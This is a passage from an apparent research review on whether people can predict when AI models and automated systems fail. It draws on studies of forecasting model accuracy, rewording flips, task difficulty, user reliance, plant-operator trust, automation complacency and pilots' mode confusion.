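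Specialists also have trouble predicting averages. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning read descriptions of tests and predicted the accuracy that models had achieved on them. Their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the overall mean every time. The predictions correlated with the true scores (0.40), so the students had some sense of which tests were harder. But they made only 140 predictions in total, and predicting a model's average on a test is a different skill from knowing which of its answers are wrong.

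Carlini (2023) ran a larger, less controlled test as a public game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. He asked visitors to his website for the probability that GPT-4 would succeed at each of 28 tasks, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses. He scored them by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a player gave to what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69. On his published results page, the average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 tasks. The exceptions were naming the capital of France and a calculus problem.

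Log-loss penalizes overconfidence severely, so this result doesn't mean that players were wrong more often than a coin toss. If nine players in ten gave the true outcome an 80% chance and the tenth gave it 0.1%, the average loss would be 0.89, even though most of them favored the true outcome. The game does show that many players were much too sure of themselves. The figures may not apply to everyday questions, because players chose to take part and Carlini may have picked tasks with surprising results.

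### Can people predict which rewording will fail?

All these studies ask people about different questions or tasks. The argument about rewording depends on whether users can tell that one wording of the same question will produce a right answer and another a wrong one. Researchers have measured these flips, but a search found no study that asks people to predict them. The claim that users can't tell which answers will flip is therefore inferred from other evidence.

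The closest experiment is by Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of the question. Some altered questions replaced one key term with another, such as "car" with "sports car". For these, people predicted 76 of 100 answers correctly. When they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, they predicted 80 correctly, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

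A score of 76% is weak evidence that people can predict flips. Replacing "car" with "sports car" can change the correct answer, so a different reply isn't necessarily a failure. When the altered question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, many participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer, which can score well without predicting any flips. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, rewording flipped 8.8% of GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA, so someone who always predicted "no flip" would be right 91% of the time. A proper test would report how many of the actual flips people identified and how many false alarms they raised.

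GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Across all seven kinds of alteration, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The survey by Vafa and colleagues includes two puzzles that are almost rewordings of each other. In both, Alice, Bob and Claire swap positions during a football match, and the text is nearly identical except for their starting positions. People who saw a model solve one puzzle became more confident that it would solve the other, but Llama-2 solved the first and failed the second. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a failure, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often.

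In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 people tried to cause flips by replacing words in film reviews so that a program would misjudge whether each review was positive or negative. They had to keep the review's meaning. The screen highlighted the words that most affected the program and showed its new verdict after every change. People succeeded on 49% of the reviews, after about 11 attempts on average. But other readers judged that only 58% of the successful changes had preserved the review's sentiment, so about 28% of all reviews had a valid flip. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded less often than the paid workers.

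An automatic method, TextFooler, changed the program's verdict on 99% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successful edits preserved the sentiment. So even with constant feedback, people missed most of the edits that would have fooled the program without changing the sentiment. But they were searching by trial and error rather than predicting the program's verdicts, and the program was a 2019-era classifier, much simpler than a modern chatbot.

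Software also has trouble predicting when a model will answer well. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing methods for predicting which slight variations of a prompt a model would answer satisfactorily, and the methods did poorly. Better ones may exist by now, but if programs built for this task struggle with it, ordinary users probably do too.

The inference is strongest for ordinary paraphrases, where people have good reason to expect the same answer and no obvious clue that it will change. It is much weaker for wordings that look difficult, such as the stacked negatives that caused GPT-5.4 to make mistakes.

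## When AI fails at tasks people find easy

Being wary of stacked negatives is one case of a general rule, which is to trust a model on easy tasks and check it on hard ones. The rule is easy to apply, because people can usually tell how hard they find a task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used an easy and a difficult version of 12 kinds of task, such as thank-you notes and moral dilemmas. Participants reported more effort on every difficult version and took longer on all but one. But the rule only works if models tend to fail on the tasks that people find hard.

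### Do models' errors follow human difficulty?

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda. For most of these subjects, the researchers found a simple feature that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They converted it to a score from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and adding 24427 and 7120 scored 35. The models received every question in 15 wordings and produced about 4.2 million answers.

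Models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. But they also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any subject, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The only clearly safe area was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

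Some questions at the lower end of the geography test were not very easy for people. Most of the people who set the scale were not experts, and a question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92. The anagrams are better evidence that AI fails at tasks people find easy, because the GPT models failed on short ones that most people would expect to solve.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. People could recognise the hard questions, but they did not reject more answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check, were the only tasks on which the models made few errors and people missed few of them.

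None of the 32 models used tools or the long step-by-step reasoning of later systems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues recorded dozens of similar failures online in models they had been unable to include, among them OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they call anecdotal, show that such failures persisted in later models, but not how common they were.

More recent evidence supports using difficulty as a guide. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training. Models got 14% to 26% of the predictions right, and human specialists about 20%. The specialists also rated each question's difficulty and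 its feasibility, meaning whether anyone could predict the result without running the experiment.

Models were more accurate on the questions that specialists had rated easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings of confidence, difficulty and feasibility had no consistent relationship with their accuracy. The specialists' ratings were therefore a better guide to where the models would fail. This is good evidence that AI errors follow some pattern people can see.

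An ordinary user may not be able to make such judgments. Three-quarters of the specialists had doctorates, and each rated questions in their own subfield after attempting them, whereas people often turn to a chatbot because they lack such expertise. The specialists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Since they got only 20% right overall, at most about a fifth of the questions can have received the top rating.

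In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that ChatGPT 3.5's success on school mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems to people and to ChatGPT, and measured difficulty by the share of people who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person.

The range of questions probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used additions of one to a hundred digits and anagrams of three to twenty letters. School mathematics problems vary much less in difficulty, so other features of a problem may matter more. Difficulty could then help predict how AI performs on very easy and very hard questions, but be of little use for those in between.

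### Predicting the average without finding the error

Even where difficulty predicts average success well, it may not identify individual errors. Suppose a model answers 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard questions, with the same payoffs as Marvin's game (4 for accepting a right answer, −16 for accepting a wrong one, 0 for working by hand).

| Difficulty | Right | Wrong | Average from accepting everything | Average from knowing the errors |
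|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Hard | 50 | 50 | −6.0 | 2.0 |

A user who accepts every answer loses an average of 1 point per question. One who accepts only the answers to easy questions and does the rest by hand gains an average of 1 point, so that rule is worth following. But a user who knew exactly which answers were wrong would gain 3 points. Knowing only how hard a question is can't close that 2-point gap, because it doesn't distinguish the five wrong answers to easy questions from the 95 right ones, or the 50 right answers to hard questions from the 50 wrong ones.

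A second model might get the 225 easiest questions right and the 75 hardest wrong. Its accuracy is also 75%, but a user who knows the cut-off can avoid every error and gain the full 3 points. Zhou and colleagues use the term "difficulty concordance" for how closely a model's results fit this pattern. They distinguish it from correlation because errors can become steadily more common as questions get harder even when there is no cut-off. In their tests, models with extra training to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw versions but less concordant.

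The mix of easy and hard questions also matters. Suppose someone asks 1,000 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the AI gets 2% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones wrong. That makes 20 wrong answers to easy questions and 10 to hard ones, so two-thirds of the errors are in answers that someone following the rule would trust.

Difficulty also can't predict most flips between right and wrong answers when a question is reworded. An ordinary paraphrase barely changes how hard a question is, so a rule based on difficulty gives the same advice whether or not the new wording will produce a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty had little effect on how sensitive the models were to wording. The models with extra training were more stable overall, but they still had unstable areas at various levels of difficulty. Some wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions but more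 on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on a hard question could do worse with it on an easy one.

### Similar work, opposite results

Difficulty is an even less useful guide to what a model can do when two tasks look equally manageable to a professional but the model can do only one. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, studied this in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

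One group of consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. The other group had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an introduction to using it, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

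Most consultants could do the second task without help, so its difficulty gave them little reason to be wary of GPT-4's answer. But the researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and they tested only one such task. The result shows how much harm such a failure can do, but not how often a model succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks similar. It also doesn't show whether the consultants expected GPT-4 to succeed or failed to spot the error in a persuasive answer.

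*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. The Digital Data Design Institute (2026) at Harvard noted that almost no rigorous field evidence on AI and professional work existed when the experiment took place. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to which consulting tasks a current model would get wrong.

### Do easy errors put people off?

People who expect a tool to succeed at easy tasks might lose more trust in it when it fails at one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered this prediction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, meaning they recorded it before collecting data. They recruited 577 American adults.

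Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams had three to seven nodes, some in a simple chain and some with a complication such as a fork. The researchers controlled the failures so that each participant saw one, three or five, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Before each attempt, participants guessed whether it would succeed and earned 10 cents for a correct guess. Afterwards they saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

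Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the software drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid exactly what the chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 60% of the time, and didn't mind the risk, should have bid 30 cents.

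| Failures seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | 50 cents × success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less after seeing more failures, as the researchers predicted. But the mean bid fell by only 6 cents, while the success rates alone would justify a fall of 20 cents. Low bids may have been reasonable, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves in this phase and might have doubted their ability to do so.

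Whether the AI failed on easy or hard diagrams made no reliable difference to participants' bids. The mean bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after hard ones. Adjusting for participants' characteristics reduced the gap to about 1 cent, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The gap did not grow when participants saw more failures. Anthis and colleagues conclude that people were not averse to jaggedness in this setting.

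The experiment could still have missed an effect large enough to matter. The margin of error was roughly 2 cents either way, so the data would fit a true gap of 3 cents, which is about how much two extra failures in ten lowered bids. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a gap of about 5 cents.

One planned test did favour the original prediction. Three failures on easy diagrams lowered bids at least as much as five on hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents. However, two extra failures lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the test could have given this result even if difficulty had no effect. The same comparison between one failure on an easy diagram and three on hard ones narrowly missed statistical significance.

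A mean bid also doesn't show whether participants had learned where the tool failed. Of the eight new diagrams, two were fairly easy, four were of medium difficulty and two were hard. Suppose one participant believes the tool fails only on easy diagrams, and bids nothing on those two and 40 cents on each of the other six. Another believes it fails only on hard diagrams, and bids nothing on those two and 40 cents on each of the rest. Both bid 30 cents on average, but their mental models are opposite. Comparing bids on easy diagrams with bids on hard ones would better test what participants had learned.

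In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five failures if those failures were on easy diagrams. After five easy failures, they also bid 9 cents less than people with more exposure to AI. Perhaps people who follow news about AI already expect it to fail in odd places. But the standard errors for these small subgroups are about as small as those for the whole sample, which would happen if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as independent. That would make the result look more certain than it is.

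Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care how clearly they can see a tool's limits, as well as whether those limits match their expectations. People readily rely on calculators, for example, even though a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. Both failure patterns in the experiment were fairly easy to notice because the ten demonstrations ran from easiest to hardest or the reverse. The researchers propose a follow-up in which failures depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect such failures to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks did. Failures caused by wording are closer to this untested case, if users notice them at all.

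### Why other experiments found an effect

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found in 2006 that errors on easy tasks undermine trust in an automated aid. Their participants looked for targets with the aid's help. In the first of two experiments, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. Those whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where it missed no targets and they most needed its help. In the second experiment, the aid also gave false alarms, and errors on easy trials again reduced trust.

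The results of the 2006 study and the diagram experiment differ partly because the participants had different tasks. In the 2006 study, they did the same job as the aid, so they could see when it missed an obvious target. Participants in the diagram experiment only watched the tool work, and a failure on a three-node diagram may not have seemed much stranger to them than one on a seven-node diagram.

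Madhavan and colleagues also measured whether people agreed with the aid on difficult trials, where the loss of trust appeared, whereas Anthis and colleagues averaged bids over diagrams of every difficulty. People in the earlier experiments could use their own judgment when they doubted the aid. In the bidding phase, nobody could earn the reward by drawing a diagram by hand, so even someone who distrusted the tool had a reason to make a low bid instead of none.

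Easy errors may have changed what people thought about AI without changing their bids. Before and after the tasks in the diagram experiment, participants answered survey questions about how useful they expected AI to be. Easy errors hurt these expectations more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The questions were also about AI in general, not the diagram tool.

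Dreyfuss and Raux found clearer effects on beliefs. They paid people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a mathematics problem. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, although its success was unrelated to difficulty. As difficulty rose, their predictions of success fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. They also lowered their estimate of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

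In another experiment, strange mistakes changed what people did as well as what they believed. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents some failed answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the answers equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 49% of participants who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the unreasonable ones. Few went on to use it (3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 people and 6).

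This experiment also shows how wording can affect trust. The researchers built it from pairs of real conversations in which users had asked Dewey the same question in different words. Dewey failed on both wordings, so these were not flips, but one answer reduced trust in Dewey more than the other.

The results for Dewey and the diagram tool may differ because participants knew different things about each system's overall record. The people who bid on diagrams had seen a summary of how often the tool failed, so they learned little more about its average success from the kind of error it made. The parents saw only errors and had to guess from them how good Dewey usually was, though most of its answers were very useful.

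### Learning to ignore difficulty

With enough feedback, many people can learn that how hard a problem is for humans doesn't predict whether an AI will solve it. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. People got 78% of the easier "blue" problems right and 23% of the harder "green" ones, while the AI got 66% of each. After each choice, participants saw whether it had succeeded. They then chose whether a person or the AI should do ten more problems of each colour.

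The best choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, which would produce an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did every problem and 10.1 if people did. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it every problem. Dreyfuss and Raux think the human-like presentation encouraged people to assume that an AI that beats humans on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones.

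Unlike most chatbot users, these participants received feedback after every choice and could see from the colours which problems belonged together. They also only had to learn which kind of problem to hand over to the AI. Because the AI failed on a third of the problems of each colour, even participants who made the best choice could not tell which of its answers to the green problems would be wrong.

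## Plant operators and pilots: trust and monitoring under imperfect automation

In most of the experiments discussed so far, people decided whether to use an AI or accept its answer. Plant operators and pilots instead supervise automation that keeps running, and they have to notice when it goes wrong, often while doing other work. Human-factors researchers studied this kind of supervision for decades before chatbots existed, and many claims about trust in AI rest on a few of their experiments.

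### A milk plant with a faulty pump

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, one of the most cited studies, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk collected in a vat, and a pump sent it through a heater. Milk that left the heater between 70 and 85 °C counted as finished product. Cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators set the heater by hand. They could either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch it to automatic control, which matched the flow to the incoming milk.

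Lee (2020) rebuilt this plant for a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, which describes the original experiment alongside the new ones. The pump could run at a different rate from the one requested, or its display could show a different rate from the real one. Each of these faults could be absent, constant or variable, which made nine versions of the plant.

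In Lee's rebuild, a constant fault made the pump run 10% faster than requested. A variable fault made the flow vary randomly around the requested rate with a standard deviation of 2%, so a typical error was about 1.6%.

In Muir and Moray's original study, the six operators, all male engineering students, trusted the pump most when it followed requests exactly, less when its error was constant, and least when its error varied. Trust followed the same order for display faults. It grew with practice when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. If Muir and Moray used the same error sizes as Lee, who set out to replicate their study fully, the variable errors were only about a sixth as large as the constant ones, yet they reduced trust more.

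This result is consistent with the argument that users can cope with failures they understand. An operator who knows that the pump runs 10% fast can request 91 litres to get about 100, but no adjustment would correct a random error.

Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. Operators used automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Monitoring reliable equipment less can be reasonable because it leaves more time for other work, but it becomes dangerous when operators trust the equipment more than it deserves.

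Distrust in one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to separate equipment. Some of this spread may have been sensible, because an operator who requests 100 litres and reads 110 can't tell from that number whether the pump is running fast or the display is wrong. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI carried over between unrelated tasks, but the same assistant performed all of them. A chatbot has no visibly separate parts like a pump and a heater, so its users have less information about how far to extend their distrust.

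### What happened when others rebuilt the plant

Lee ran the plant experiment twice with students in Japan. The first study had 12 men, and the second had 12 engineering students, half of them women. Some participants let the vat run dry and crashed the plant, which left nine people in the first analysis and ten in the second. The table shows averages of the ratings Lee published for overall trust in the pump, on a scale from 0 to 100.

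| Location of the fault | Study | No error | Constant error | Variable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump's response | First | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Pump's response | Second | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| Display | First | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Display | Second | 83.6 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

(Lee's text gives higher averages for the second study's display conditions, but in the same order.)

In both studies, variable display errors lowered overall trust compared with an accurate display. No other effect of the faults on overall trust was reliable. Variable errors in the pump's response barely lowered it. Constant ones seem to have lowered it by 4 to 6 points, the reverse of the original order, although this difference could be due to chance.

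The constant error also did more harm to production than the variable one. In the first study, operators pasteurised 90.8% of the milk when the pump had a constant error and 95.1% when the error varied. In the second study, the figures were 83.6% and 89.2%. A pump that always runs fast will drain the vat unless someone corrects it, whereas small random errors mostly cancel out, so operators who cared about their score had good reason to mind the constant error more.

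The best remaining evidence that variable errors do more harm comes from a separate question in the second study, which asked students how much they trusted the display itself. Ratings averaged 74.8 for an accurate display, 73.3 for one that always read 10% high and 59.6 for one that varied at random. But a number that jumps about is easier to notice than a steady offset, which looks like a normal reading. The students may therefore have lost trust because they could see the variable error rather than because they couldn't predict it.

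FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 journal version of Lee's first study as a failed replication. The failure that drew most attention was about how trust develops. Muir had proposed that people trust a machine first because they can predict what it does, then because they find it dependable, and finally because they have faith that it will handle new situations. The 1996 experiment found the opposite order. In Lee's first study, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage.

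*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which dependability was again the best predictor of trust at the start, while predictability and faith mattered later. These failures to replicate partly overlap, because Lee's second study draws on the same work.

These results don't show that predictability is unimportant to users. Lee measured dependability by asking how far operators could count on the pump to do its job. That is close to asking whether they trusted it, so the two answers would be expected to agree. The predictability question asked whether operators could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment. With nine people and closely related questions, the analysis gives little evidence about which belief caused the trust.

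The evidence linking trust to use was weaker. Across all the runs in Lee's first study, trust correlated at 0.31 with time spent under automatic control. The calculation treats 324 runs by nine people as independent, although three of those people used only manual control and another three used only automatic. In the second study, the correlation was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

Operators also used automatic control less in the original experiment (12% of the time) than in Lee's first study (64%) or second (27%). Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original took place in the 1980s. Other possible explanations are the participants' nationality and the bonus payments in the original. Lee recorded production, manual commands and time under automatic control, but not monitoring, so the finding that operators watch the pump less when they trust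 it more still rests on the original experiment.

Lee and See report that operators' trust falls after a brief failure and then recovers, but that during a lasting failure it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. Trust may not recover fully if an operator has switched to manual control, because the operator no longer sees how the automatic controller performs. Marvin's players faced a similar problem when they overrode too much of its advice.

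### Steady reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found that people caught fewer of a machine's failures when its reliability was steady than when it varied. They had expected steady but imperfect automation to make people complacent, because a person who sees a machine behave the same way each time forms a fixed view of it and stops paying attention. The finding counts against the idea that unpredictable machines are harder to supervise.

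Twenty-four adults did a simulated flight task with three jobs. They manually kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. An automatic system did the third job, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved off centre. The automation usually detected and fixed the problem. When it failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

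For half the participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%) of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. On average, the automation therefore missed the same number of malfunctions in both groups.

After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. The constant group's detection rate stayed low, with no significant difference between people whose automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions and people whose automation caught 56.25%. People therefore grew complacent even when the automation missed nearly half. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

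Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When other tasks competed for their attention, participants were much worse at detecting automation failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching the gauges was their only job, the difference disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently.

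Lee and See report a related experiment, in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The questionnaire measures a general tendency to trust automation, so high scorers would be expected to catch fewer. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. The result also complicates the plant finding that operators monitor automation less when they trust it more.

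These differences have a large effect on safety. Suppose the automation catches 87.5% of malfunctions. If the person catches 80% of the rest, 2.5% of all malfunctions go unnoticed, but if the person catches only 18.7% of the rest, about 10% do. A more reliable machine can therefore be less safe than a less reliable one if people supervise it less carefully.

The gauge experiments are evidence that variability doesn't always make supervision worse. But they test whether it matters if the automation's overall failure rate changes, not whether it matters if individual failures are predictable. Malfunctions came at irregular intervals and equally often on all four gauges, so neither group could tell which malfunction the automation would miss.

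A language model whose average accuracy is stable but whose individual answers are unpredictably right or wrong is more like the constant condition, because its overall failure rate doesn't change in a way that would alert the user. If the result carries over, users could be less watchful when a model's average accuracy is stable than when it varies. But the experiments didn't involve language models, and most users of a language model don't know precisely how often it has failed in the last ten minutes.

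### Watching more and knowing where to look

The variable group's advantage probably came from general watchfulness, because nothing marked particular gauges as more likely to fail. Participants may also have noticed that good and bad blocks alternated, and watched more closely in the bad ones. They would then have been anticipating when malfunctions were likely, though not which kind. Comparing the two groups doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

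General watchfulness worked well in this task because anyone who looked at a failed gauge could see that its pointer was off centre. Watching more is much less useful when failures look like successes. A chatbot user, for example, can read a wrong answer and accept it, as people did with hard questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

Checking takes more effort when users don't know where errors are likely to be. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and checking an answer takes a minute and reveals any error. A user who doesn't know where the errors are has to check about 80 answers to catch eight of them. If eight of the errors fall among 20 answers of a recognisable kind, the user can catch those eight in 20 minutes instead of about 80.

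Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant differences on the joystick and fuel tasks in the gauge experiment, so the variable group's extra vigilance did not measurably worsen its performance on those tasks. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

In another experiment in the same report, automating one of the three jobs improved performance on some of the others, at least until participants had practised. When the researchers planted small deviations in the automated job, participants reported half of them in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and a quarter in fuel management. They made these reports only after a block ended, so they may have noticed other deviations and forgotten them. Only six people supervised each automated job. Still, the figures suggest that people shifted their attention to other things, which is usually the reason for automating a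 job.

A direct test of anticipatory monitoring would compare operators who are told where failures tend to occur with operators who are told only how often they occur, measuring how many failures each group catches and how much other work it finishes. Neither the plant nor the gauge experiments did this. Lee came closer in a driving simulator study that gave some drivers more detailed information than others about a partially automated car, but it mainly measured their trust in the car. The benefit of anticipatory monitoring is therefore a reasonable inference, but these experiments don't measure its size.

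### Pilots surprised by fixed rules

Airline pilots receive far more training than the students who ran the milk plant, and their automation follows fixed rules, but it can still surprise them. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots work with the flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route and control an aircraft's speed and altitude.

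The system has many modes, and the same control can do different things in different modes. It has at least five ways just to change altitude. It can also change mode without a new command, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or climbs too steeply to maintain a safe speed. Pilots therefore need to know which mode is active and what will happen next. The cockpit spreads this information over several displays.

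Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a 60-minute route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this type. The other six were about to finish training for it. The simulator had all the relevant instruments but did not move. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and said.

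The researchers designed the flight to expose problems found in an earlier survey and in training sessions. They introduced unusual events and asked questions during quiet periods, so that pilots could answer in the cockpit rather than from memory in a classroom. Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with most routine tasks, such as changing the route, but other situations caused trouble for most of them.

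| What the pilots had to know | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 |
| Both main mode indications to expect during takeoff | 5 |
| The altitude at which the "go-around" mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| How the system controls speed in one common descent mode | 9 |

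The aborted takeoff shows how an incomplete mental model can lead to a dangerous action. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles drive the engines towards takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the automation, the automation pushes them forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they described what they would do. Three of them realised the omission when the researchers asked about it, so they knew the fact but had not used it when they needed it. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented.

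In other cases, the aircraft's behaviour visibly surprised the pilots, as when eight of the 20 selected the automatic approach mode without first setting a lower altitude and the aircraft didn't start to descend. The system was following its rules by keeping to the altitude the pilot had set.

Later, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related indicators vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods take this as evidence that removing an indicator is a poor way to announce a problem. It also shows that even with the display in view, a pilot has to expect an indicator to be there to notice that it is missing.

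These surprises occurred because the system's rules were too many and too conditional for most pilots to keep in mind, not because it behaved randomly. In the terms used by Bansal and colleagues, the rules were stable but not parsimonious. A language model can surprise its users for a similar reason even when random sampling is switched off.

The flight management system usually did what its designers intended, but the pilots misunderstood what that was. By contrast, a language model that gives a wrong answer has failed at its task, so a chatbot user mainly needs a mental model of where its answers are wrong. A user who changes a setting or gives an agent permission to act also needs to know what the system will do, as the pilots did.

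Pilots' confusion about which mode the automation is in can be fatal. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner crash at Bangalore in which a pilot put the aircraft into a descent mode without realising it. The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained the selected speed by descending too fast. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

The simulator results don't show how often such surprises happen on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble. The 20 participants were also volunteers. The pilots described some actions, including the aborted takeoff, instead of performing them, so a pilot who forgot to mention the automatic throttles might still have disconnected them in a real emergency.

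Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new settings, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups differed greatly on only three of the scenario's tasks, and experienced pilots still had trouble with the unusual events.

Sarter and Woods suggest that experience left these gaps because pilots relied on a few modes they knew well and avoided the rest, and because situations that would have exposed what they didn't know seldom arose. After the simulated flight, one pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sticking to familiar functions is sensible for safety, but it prevents people from learning the limits of what they know.

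### What carries over to general-purpose AI

In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) caution against applying older findings directly to consumer technology. Automation was once used mostly in specific jobs by highly trained people, such as those flying an aircraft or controlling an industrial process. General-purpose AI is even further from those settings than the digital cameras and parking aids that Pak and colleagues mention.

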